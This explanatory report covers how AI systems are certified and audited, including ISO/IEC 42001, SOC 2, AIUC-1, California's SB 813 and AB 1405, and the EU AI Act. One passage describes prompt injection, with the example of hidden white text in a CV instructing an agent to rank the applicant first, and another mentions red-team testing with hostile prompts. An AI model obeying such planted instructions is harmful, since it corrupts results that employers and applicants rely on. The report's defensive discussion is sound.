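# Validating and certifying AI models: what automated conformity assessment can and cannot establish

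## What certifying an AI model involves

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, service, person or organisation meets a published requirement. It is one form of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, defines as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) write the international rules that laboratories, inspectors and certifiers follow. The vocabulary grew out of certifying manufactured goods, and certifiers now apply it to AI.

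Suppose a supplier trains an AI model to score job applicants' CVs against a job description. An employer buys a product built on the model. The product collects applications, sorts them by score and shows a recruiter the first twenty names. The employer's lawyers want assurance that the ranking is accurate, fair and legal. Whoever provides that assurance must first decide exactly what to assess.

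### The model and the system around it

An AI model is the trained program. An AI system is a product or service that uses one or more models for a stated purpose, together with its data, interface and users. The European Union's AI Act makes this distinction in a recital, under which a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. The European Commission treats most AI agents as systems because they usually have some sort of interface.

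In practice, the line between an AI model and an AI system is blurred. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", many of which define a model merely as part of a system. For neural networks, the paper proposes that the model consists of the architecture and the trained parameters (the numbers learned from data), and that everything else belongs to the system.

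The distinction between a model and the system built around it has mattered in real disputes. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because system-level components had led the model to produce the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used in training, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service. The disclosures did not change the model, which may still have contained the data.

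The CV-ranking model could be part of a product that shows recruiters every applicant, or one that rejects the bottom half overnight. An accuracy test on the model holds for both products, but a finding about human oversight holds for at most one of them.

### From a law to a certificate

The whole process fits on one line:

value or law → requirement → standard → test or audit → evidence → decision → certificate → surveillance

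Certifying an AI model begins with something people want, such as employers not discriminating. Someone has to state that aim as a requirement, and the first failures happen at this step. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) found that early drafts of AI governance standards either deliberately left "responsible" undefined or defined it in detail that did not necessarily match what governments or societies want. It argued that governments, rather than standards committees, have to settle such aims. Otherwise certifiers do not know what to look for, and buyers cannot compare certificates.

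A standard turns the requirement into characteristics that an assessor can check, often with a method for checking them. Standards typically fail by leaving something out. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee pot: a standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element does not make the pot safe. A hiring standard that covered the model's scores but not the cut-off the employer applies to them would have the same defect. The primer also distinguishes design standards, which might require a water pipe to be copper of a given gauge, from performance standards, which might require it to withstand a given pressure. For the CV-ranking model, a design standard might forbid names and photographs as inputs, while a performance standard might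 cap the difference between the shortlisting rates of men and women. A model can easily meet that design standard and fail the performance standard, because schools, hobbies and career breaks also carry information about sex.

The next step is examination, which ISO/IEC divide into testing, inspection and audit. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure. Inspection examines the object and determines whether it conforms. An audit gathers information and evaluates objectively how far the requirements are met. A test can go wrong by measuring something other than the property it is named for (the problem of construct validity) or by using the wrong sample. For example, testing a hiring model on CVs from last year's applicants to an engineering firm gives weak evidence about how it will rank nurses.

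Software is also hard to certify because nobody can test it exhaustively. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, describes how the bodies that assess medical devices in the EU handled this under the earlier directives. They expected manufacturers of software devices to submit to full quality assurance, an assessment of how the company designs, builds and monitors its products, because checks on the finished product gave too little assurance. In such an assessment, an auditor collects evidence about how the developers work and makes a reasonable but uncertain inference about the software's quality.

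ISO/IEC place a review between the test results and the certification decision, in which someone considers whether the sampling and tests were suitable and adequate. A program that issues a pass whenever a score clears a threshold omits this review, unless a person has already done it for every product the program will assess.

A certificate applies only within its scope, which readers tend to forget. If it was issued for one version of the CV-ranking product, used for warehouse jobs in Germany, it does not cover other versions, jobs or countries. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity also does not by itself give contractual or other legal guarantees.

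Surveillance, the last step, means repeating some of the checks so that the statement stays valid. Carnahan and Phelps explain that private certifiers of radio transmitters in the United States must take samples from the supplier or the market, test them again and report every year to the Federal Communications Commission. A radio on a shop shelf doesn't change, but the supplier of the CV-ranking model may retrain it every few months under the same name, and the employer may start to use it for other jobs. If the certifier checks only once a year, the certificate may describe a version of the model that has since been replaced.

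### Validation and verification

Verification and validation are the terms that cause the most confusion. Verification means checking whether a model meets its specification, while validation means checking whether it serves its intended use. Suppose the specification requires a hiring model to rank the better of two candidates first in at least 85% of pairs, where "better" means that recruiters ranked the candidate higher in the past. An engineer who runs the test and gets 87% has verified the model. Validating it would also require evidence that ranking people as past recruiters did finds employees who do the job well, which the test does not provide.

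In ISO/IEC's usage, validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, and verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation data" to mean examples held back to tune a model during training. Certification, by contrast, is a third party's statement, and verification and validation can supply evidence for it.

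Testing, evaluation, validation and verification do not yet have settled definitions for AI. When NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, its first request to the public was for input on how to define them.

### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

Conformity assessors fall into three groups according to their interest in the result. The supplier is the first party, and its statement that its own product conforms is called a declaration. The second party is the buyer or anyone else with a user's interest. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user, and only its statement counts as certification. ISO/IEC treat an assessment by an outside consultant as first-party if the consultant acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control. They count regulators who protect consumers as second parties because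 these regulators represent users.

Any of the three parties may run a test, as the matrix in the Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* shows. A published accuracy score for the CV-ranking model is therefore not a certificate, and a reader has to find out who produced it. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's declaration the general choice where a nonconforming product would do little harm, where there are suitable penalties for putting such products on the market, or where there are suitable ways to remove them.

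An independent third party may still be incompetent, so an authority accredits certifiers by examining them and recognising that they are competent, impartial and consistent. CEN-CENELEC call accreditation the last level of public control, and they arrange the rules in five levels. Level 5 contains the requirements for the product or organisation. Level 4 contains the rules for carrying out assessments in a particular field, and level 3 contains the rules for assessments in general. At level 2 the accreditation body checks the certifier's competence, and level 1 contains the rules for accreditation bodies. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies, which have no level above them, declare their own compliance and may be assessed by peers from other organisations.

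In a recent example from the United Kingdom, UKAS, the national accreditation body, gave BSI, the British Standards Institution, its first accreditation to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the management of AI. Accreditation includes witnessed assessments, in which the accreditor's staff observe a certifier at work. During the pilot, UKAS was conducting these in the UK, the USA, China and India, with seven certifiers in a first group and twelve more in a second. BSI (2025) announced its accreditation on 17 November 2025 and warned of a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited AI auditors, though it has a commercial interest in emphasising this danger because it sells accredited certification.

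In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, who are staff of the German accreditation body DAkkS, maintain that only an accredited body may certify. However, the definition of certification in the international vocabulary requires only a third party, so an unaccredited body can meet it. An employer who receives an "AI certificate" should therefore look for the accreditor's name as well as the certifier's.

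### Product certificates, management-system certificates and attestation reports

A supplier of hiring software can show its customers at least three kinds of document, and they answer different questions.

To certify a product, a certifier works under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, and combines several kinds of examination. Kuch and Kirmes assign inspection or testing to datasets, and inspection, testing or validation to models. They reserve certification, which includes surveillance, for the complete system. Under this scheme, "certifying an AI model" is imprecise, because the assessor examines the model but certifies the system that contains it.

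A management-system certificate concerns the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main one for AI. It requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. According to *ISO 42001 Explained*, by the certifier DQS, an accredited body audits the company in two stages, issues the certificate and then returns periodically. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, lists Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. She notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained it for parts of their AI operations, and that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that Gemini is free from bias. The supplier of the CV-ranking model could hold the certificate and still ship a model that ranks women too low. The auditor would have confirmed only that the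 company has a process for finding and dealing with such a fault.

An attestation report is an accountant's signed opinion on what a company's management claims. The common type in the software industry is SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* presents it as one of several assurance services that the institute's members may offer. It does not result in a certificate, although companies often advertise it as if it did. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) describes what a "type 2" report contains. Management describes the system and asserts in writing that the description is accurate and that the system's controls were suitably designed and worked throughout a stated period. The auditor then gives an opinion on those assertions and lists the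 tests and their results. The report is meant for readers who know the system, such as customers and business partners, and not for the public. Its criteria concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An employer can learn a good deal from a clean SOC 2 report about how the supplier guards applicants' data, but nothing about whether the ranking is fair.

### What a program can measure

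ISO/IEC allow requirements to be detailed or general. Under their definition of inspection, an inspector determines conformity with general requirements, but not detailed ones, "on the basis of professional judgement". This distinction is important for anyone who hopes to automate inspection. The table applies it to five requirements that the CV-ranking system might face.

| Requirement | Kind | What software can do |
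|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy: at least 85% of pairs in the right order, on a named test set with agreed answers | Measurable outright | Run the test and report pass or fail |
| Limit on differences between groups | Measurable after a choice | Calculate the difference, once someone has chosen the groups, the measure and the threshold |
| Adequate documentation | Judgement | Check that every section exists and has text in it |
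| Effective human oversight | Judgement | Count how often recruiters depart from the ranking |
| Lawful purpose | Judgement | Compare the stated purpose with a list of prohibited uses |

Software can easily check whether a difference between groups exceeds a limit, but somebody has to decide which rate to compare. Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job, and an AI system shortlists 100 of the men and 40 of the women. The shortlisting rates are 25% and 20%, so the system fails a rule that allows a gap of three percentage points. Now suppose a panel judges 125 of the men and 50 of the women to be qualified, and the shortlist includes 80 of those men and 32 of those women. Qualified men and qualified women were shortlisted at the same rate, 64%, so the system passes a rule that compares those rates. Both calculations are correct, and choosing between them means deciding what employers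 owe to applicants.

Even a perfect measurement of how often people override a model may not show whether human oversight works. If recruiters depart from the ranking in 1% of cases, the ranking may be excellent, or the recruiters may be clicking through it without reading. Someone has to watch them at work, ask whether they understand the scores, and find out what happens to recruiters who overrule the ranking too often. Documentation also requires judgment. A program can check that the section on known limitations contains 400 words, but an assessor has to judge whether an employer who read them would know when to distrust the ranking.

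This is roughly the difference between conformity with performance requirements and conformity with ethical or legal ones. Performance requirements tend to include a number, while ethical and legal requirements tend to use adjectives such as "adequate", "effective" and "appropriate". The match is imperfect, since a law can set an exact limit, and the accuracy requirement in the table can be measured directly only because someone has already chosen the test set, the agreed answers and the figure of 85%.

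### Procedures in place, tests unfinished

Kuch and Kirmes argue that the procedures for certifying AI largely exist, but the tests do not. They consider ISO/IEC 17065 abstract enough to handle complicated objects, and certifiers already use it for products that mix software and hardware in heavily regulated fields such as medical electronics. They therefore see no need for new rules on how to certify. They say AI still lacks certification schemes for particular sectors and technologies and, above all, agreed quantities to measure. No standard sets how much bias in a dataset is acceptable, or at what point a model counts as robust. The test procedures also need to give comparable results across many products, which a developer's in-house tests do not have to do, and laboratories may need reference datasets to check themselves against.

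They think the existing methods give a certain level of reliability for systems whose workings people can read, such as those built from explicit rules. They would assess deep neural networks indirectly, through the organisation's management system and monitoring in use, and they call management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available" for such models. This view calls for some caution because DAkkS accredits certifiers and has an interest in the accredited system being seen as sufficient. Their argument also concedes a lot, because if trust rests on the supplier's organisation, nobody has yet shown that the ranking of CVs is fair.

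Certification procedures have developed further since Kuch and Kirmes wrote, because ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, came out in 2025. Measurement methods have developed more slowly. In January 2026, NIST introduced its draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, by writing that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge" and that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of evaluation. A best-practice document on AI evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), published in July on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results. These omissions do not prove that the knowledge is missing, and the document refers readers elsewhere for guidance on AI agents. But a certifier of the CV-ranking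 system would need both a test made for hiring and a rule for interpreting its scores.

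## Markets for AI certificates: AIUC-1 and California's verification organisations

Companies already buy and sell AI certificates, even though the field has few agreed measurements, because buyers cannot see the quality of AI products for themselves. An employer choosing between two CV-ranking products can compare their prices and interfaces but cannot see how carefully each supplier tested its model. The economist George Akerlof explained the consequences in 1970 using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price for average quality, and at that price the owners of good cars may prefer not to sell. A certificate can help by making quality visible, and careful suppliers will pay for one if it lets them charge more.

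### How strict a certifier has to be

Suppose half of suppliers build their products carefully and half do not. A carefully built product costs $80,000 a year to provide and is worth $100,000 to an employer. A carelessly built one costs $30,000 and is worth $40,000. An employer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $70,000, the average value, so the careful suppliers lose money and leave the market. Now suppose a certifier offers to test any product for $10,000. If only carefully built products pass, their suppliers can charge up to $100,000 and spend $90,000, including the test, so they stay.

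If half of the careless products also pass, the certificate covers 150 products worth $80,000 on average, and the careful suppliers leave again because they cannot recover their $90,000. With these figures, the certifier has to stop at least four out of five careless products to keep the careful suppliers in business. Careless suppliers will keep applying, because a product that costs them $40,000, including the test, may sell for twice as much.

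Employers find it at least as hard to judge a certifier as to judge a product. Certifiers who compete for suppliers' fees can win customers by working faster or charging less, but also by passing more products. An experiment with auditors in India confirmed this danger. The market therefore needs an overseer who checks the certifiers and can exclude the lax ones.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, proposes a market that governments oversee. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, develop requirements, procedures and monitoring technology and sell them as a service to the companies they regulate. The government licenses several private regulators in each field and sets the outcomes they must achieve. They can compete on cost, for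 instance, but not by falling short on public protection, because a regulator that misses the government's outcomes cannot keep its licence.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from a private regulator. Governments would also authorise these regulators to collect fines from their customers or impose requirements on them.

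Under this scheme, a state might require hiring software to keep the gap between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women below a set maximum. One private regulator might collect every customer's shortlists each month and analyse them with software. Another might send in matched pairs of invented CVs. Suppliers would choose whichever regulator was cheaper or less of a nuisance. The state would check the gap among each regulator's customers, so it wouldn't need to know in advance which method works best.

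This freedom to experiment is a large part of the appeal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a proposal that draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more regulatory work than they can now. It argues for competition between private bodies partly as a way to discover how to govern with such tools.

However, the scheme depends on the government being able to measure the outcome, as it can by counting shortlisted applicants. The government cannot learn much about the regulators of the most capable AI models from a few years without a catastrophe, because careful and careless regulators would probably both have a clean record. It would have to judge their methods instead, which would require agreed tests that AI still lacks.

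### AIUC-1: tests, audits and retests

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, not backed by a government licence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. In a description that KPMG reproduces, AIUC says it has founders from Anthropic and had help from the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the non-profit research organisation MITRE.

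The standard has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing for companies seeking help with certification, lists 51 requirements across these parts, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. A control is a specific measure, such as a filter or an approval step, that a supplier uses to meet a requirement. Many of the risks are specific to agents. One is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent will read. If the CV-ranking product worked as an agent, an applicant might add a line of white text to their CV telling it to rank them first.

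An agent must pass technical tests and an audit. AIUC tests it with thousands of hostile prompts and scenarios, which Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company with a certified product, says come from real incidents. A human auditor examines evidence about how the supplier built and runs the agent. Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, reviews production code, configuration and logs, among other evidence. The audit takes place once a year and the tests at least once a quarter. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so a buyer needs to know which edition a certificate refers to.

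According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC usually looks for gaps between the agent and the standard, helps the supplier close them and runs the tests before the audit takes place.

Software can easily send an agent ten thousand hostile messages and record how often it leaks a customer's address. AIUC-1's parts on safety and society are harder to test this way. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that they include categories that depend on judgement, where a supplier can satisfy a requirement with documents alone. He advises buyers to ask which tests support those two parts, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

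He also found that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data to submit for certification. A supplier could get a version of its CV-ranking agent that only reads applications certified, then sell a version that also sends rejection letters.

Some of the certificates issued so far are narrow in scope. The accounting firm KPMG obtained one for aIQ Capture, a voice agent that interviews the firm's own professionals and summarises what they know. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG, quoted in CFO Dive, called the certificate "evidence of rigor" that does not eliminate risks. Fieldguide holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report alongside its AIUC-1 certificate.

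### One company in several roles

Accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers of AI management systems, and they neither wrote the standard nor sell anything that depends on it. Under AIUC-1, one company oversees the certifiers, writes the standard and sells products that depend on it.

| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | ISO and IEC | AIUC, with outside contributors |
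| Approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies such as UKAS | AIUC |
| Tests the product | Nobody, since the standard concerns the organisation | AIUC |
| Audits the supplier and writes the report | Certifier | An auditor that the supplier chooses |
| Issues the certificate | Certifier | AIUC |
| Sells insurance on the strength of it | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |

The auditors are separate firms. AIUC first accredited Schellman, a specialist in compliance audits, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November. The British certifier BSI offers the part of the audit that covers policies, processes and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). BSI had earlier warned customers about unaccredited AI auditors, and in this scheme the owner, AIUC, accredits the auditors itself.

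Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. According to the publicity for Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, the tester likewise has "skin in the game" through insurance tied to Lloyd's of London. The publicity also includes the claim that the certificate cannot become a mere formality, because an agent either passes thousands of attacks or does not.

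An insurer that expects to pay when an AI agent leaks data or sends money to the wrong account has good reason to test for both. How strong that reason is depends on how AIUC and the insurers at Lloyd's split each loss. An insurer has far less reason to look for harms that seldom lead to a claim. If a CV-ranking agent places qualified women too low, most of them will never find out, few will sue and the insurer will pay little. AIUC also chooses the attacks and its customer chooses which agent to submit, so passing thousands of attacks is only as informative as those choices.

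On 19 October 2026, AIUC and the accountants' institute AICPA announced a joint offering, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. They presented it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the institute's SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. The two complement each other because SOC 2 covers a supplier's general controls but not risks such as prompt injection. The offering is still in a pilot phase, with the full launch expected in early 2027, according to the AICPA's own Journal of Accountancy. Accountants bring enforceable rules on independence, which a startup cannot create by itself, but AIUC still has a financial interest in the certificate.

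### California's two laws

California has started to set up a public overseer. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors.

SB 813 authorises California's Government Operations Agency to designate verification organisations. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements for applicants, the criteria for choosing among them and the procedures for suspending or removing organisations. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, sets no date for the first designation.

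An applicant must show its qualifications and list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant employs people with enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay it at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. Once designated, an organisation must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that could affect its independence.

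No AI company has to use a verification organisation. SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or running an AI system in California, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to comply with such a standard does not by itself make a company liable, and the state does not endorse any system.

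From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the same agency. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to disclose which standards they apply and their basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. They must also give the audited company a signed report that states the audit's limitations, such as material gaps in evidence or access, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

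The independence rules bar auditors from evaluating their own work, including any system or process they materially designed for the client. Auditors also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous twelve months, worked for the client with material responsibility for its subject. An individual may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking such a job for twelve months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor may join the client once the audit ends.

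AB 1405 treats accountants who follow their profession's own standards as meeting its independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This gives accounting firms an advantage in the new market and makes the AICPA's rules part of the state's oversight.

Registration is much weaker than accreditation, which involves watching a certifier at work. California will publish what auditors disclose about themselves and take reports of misconduct, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to examine auditors' competence before they register. Auditors have a legal duty to assign people with the necessary skills, but the agency would normally learn of a breach only after somebody complained.

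The laws also cover fewer audits than their titles suggest. Both define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". If the supplier of the CV-ranking product bought an AIUC-1 audit only to reassure customers, that audit would probably fall outside the definition. AIUC could then keep helping customers close gaps and testing the result, even if the rule against evaluating one's own work would forbid this in a covered audit.

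### What would make developers buy an assessment

The 2025 draft of SB 813 offered AI developers a much stronger reason to seek certification. According to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have presented a plan for dealing with specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. It would then have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met its requirements.

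Developers of certified models would have gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If someone injured by a certified model had sued, the court would have begun by assuming that the developer was careful, and the victim would have had to produce evidence against this. The law firm Pillsbury described the protection as a powerful defence against civil liability. It would have made certificates valuable even to developers whose customers never asked for one, and developers would have gained the most from a lenient certifier. Victims would have borne the consequences of that certifier's mistakes, though they had no part in choosing it.

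The legislature removed the presumption and later much of the state oversight that had replaced it. By January 2026, the bill relied on a new state commission and on verification organisations, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). In a later version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, the commission would have written two levels of standards: a minimum for legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. The enacted law has no commission and does not require the agency to write safety standards. It requires working groups to help identify standards, with members including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

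California thus adopted the private assessors proposed in the theory of regulatory markets, but it neither required developers to hire them nor set the outcomes they must achieve. Demand will have to come from customers, from insurers, and from developers who want evidence to show a court.

Illinois requires annual audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A compulsory scheme includes developers who expect a bad result, who are the most likely to avoid a voluntary one. But it also creates customers who may want only a signature from the auditor, so the rules on auditor independence matter more.

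### Auditors before standards

Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors. She said a registry without clear standards would encourage poor or inconsistent audits and breed distrust. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a software industry group, also opposed the bill. Both organisations represent businesses that might have to pay for audits, but Bennett's objection is sound. If two registered auditors apply different tests to the CV-ranking product and disagree, a registry gives an employer no way to decide between them.

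Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied at the same hearing that business could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. He called the bill a good first step. The comparison with accounting only partly supports his argument, because financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, and AI auditors have nothing as settled for fairness or safety. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

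California's agency must finish its work on verification organisations a year before registration becomes compulsory, and auditors must disclose their methods when they register. The working groups could use those disclosures to see which methods are in use and compare them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements. If later laws require audits, legislators will want a list of people who can perform them.

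The British government preferred, in its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, to start by certifying the professionals who assess AI. It thought certifying their methods was premature because the standards were still developing. A qualified assessor can use judgement where no fixed procedure exists, which helps in a young field. But a professional qualification does not make two assessors' results comparable, and buyers want comparable results.

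Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot helps explain why the methods are so hard to settle. In 2025 it paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications. The testers often had to start by working out with the organisation which failures mattered in its application. Suitable test data seldom existed, so they had to create it. Some testers also examined the intermediate steps, because checking only the final answer could hide where an application went wrong. Testers often used language models to grade the outputs, and found that people had to design and check this grading carefully. Much of the work went into decisions that come before any automated test can run, and those decisions differed between applications.

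The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation, draws the related conclusion that no single kind of assessment serves every purpose, and that the scope of an assessment and the independence of the assessor have to suit its intended use. A supplier's own engineers may be the best people to search a CV-ranking model for unknown faults, but a rejected applicant who wants to know whether the ranking was lawful needs an outsider with access to the model, the data and the employer's cut-off. California's laws help to secure the outsider's independence but do not give an auditor any right of access. If a developer refuses to hand over the data, the auditor's remedy is to record the gap in the report.

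## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires many AI systems to be assessed before they go on sale, but usually lets the supplier carry out the assessment. It takes this approach from the product-safety law that already covers toys, lifts and medical devices. In California, by contrast, AI companies can decide whether to have their products assessed at all.

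### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

EU product-safety laws state essential requirements in general terms and leave the detail to technical standards. The rules on toys, for example, forbid small parts that a child under three could swallow or inhale. A European standard turns this into a test with a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide. If a loose part fits inside the cylinder, the toy fails.

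A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the European standards organisations. Their committees draft the standard, and the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to show that the product does not conform. Suppliers may comply in some other way, but then they have to show themselves that the product meets the requirements.

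The Commission has requested AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity. It could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands, because that standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a supplier of hiring software no presumption of conformity.

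The method suits toys because the cylinder measures almost exactly what the law regulates. Human oversight has no comparable test, so a committee writing a standard for it has to decide how much a recruiter must understand about an AI system's ranking of candidates.

### The CV-ranking product's duties

The Act's strictest rules for products apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, or are such products themselves. The others are stand-alone systems in eight areas listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The employment entry covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, including the CV-ranking product.

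A supplier may argue that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, and a program that scores applicants from their personal data almost certainly does. Suppliers who rely on the exception must still register the system in an EU database, but a 2026 amendment removed the requirement to include a summary of their reasons.

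Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system, and Article 17 requires the supplier, which the Act calls the "provider", to run a quality management system. The table shows how far software could help with each duty.

| Duty | What software could supply | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Tests against thresholds set in advance, and an up-to-date list of risks and incidents | Which risks are foreseeable, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
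| Data (Article 10) | Counts of errors, gaps and group sizes | Whether the data are relevant and "sufficiently representative" |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Drafts from development records, and a check for missing parts | Whether an assessor could judge compliance from it |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Automatic logs | Which events are worth recording |
| Information for the employer (Article 13) | A check that the stated accuracy matches the test results | Whether a recruiter could interpret a score properly |
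| Human oversight (Article 14) | A means of overriding or stopping the system, and a count of its use | Whether recruiters understand the ranking and resist relying on it too much |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Error rates and simulated attacks | Which measures to use, and what level is "appropriate" |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Records of versions, approvals and deadlines | Whether the procedures are adequate and staff follow them |

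Logging checks come closest to full automation, human oversight checks are probably furthest from it, and accuracy checks fall in between. A program can measure that the CV-ranking model orders 87% of pairs correctly, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for hiring tools. Researchers have tried to turn Article 15 and other provisions into benchmarks, but each attempt adds choices that the legislators did not make.

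Measuring bias can itself raise a legal question, because a supplier who wants to compare shortlisting rates by ethnic origin needs data that EU privacy law specially protects. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows suppliers to process such data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner. Software can enforce the deletion date, but a person has to decide whether synthetic data would have been adequate.

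Once the assessment is complete, the supplier signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for compliance. It puts the CE marking on the system, in digital form if it sells the system digitally, and registers the system in the EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years. A program could fill in all the forms, but the supplier is still responsible for their contents.

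### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 assigns the assessment according to the kind of system.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, suppliers must use "internal control", the procedure in Annex VI. As the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out, the supplier verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the essential requirements. Finally, it verifies that its development process and its monitoring of the product after sale match the documentation. No notified body takes part. (A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale.)

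In conformity assessment terms, the result is a first-party declaration, not a certificate. The CE marking on the CV-ranking product therefore does not show an employer that anyone outside the supplier has examined it. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking.

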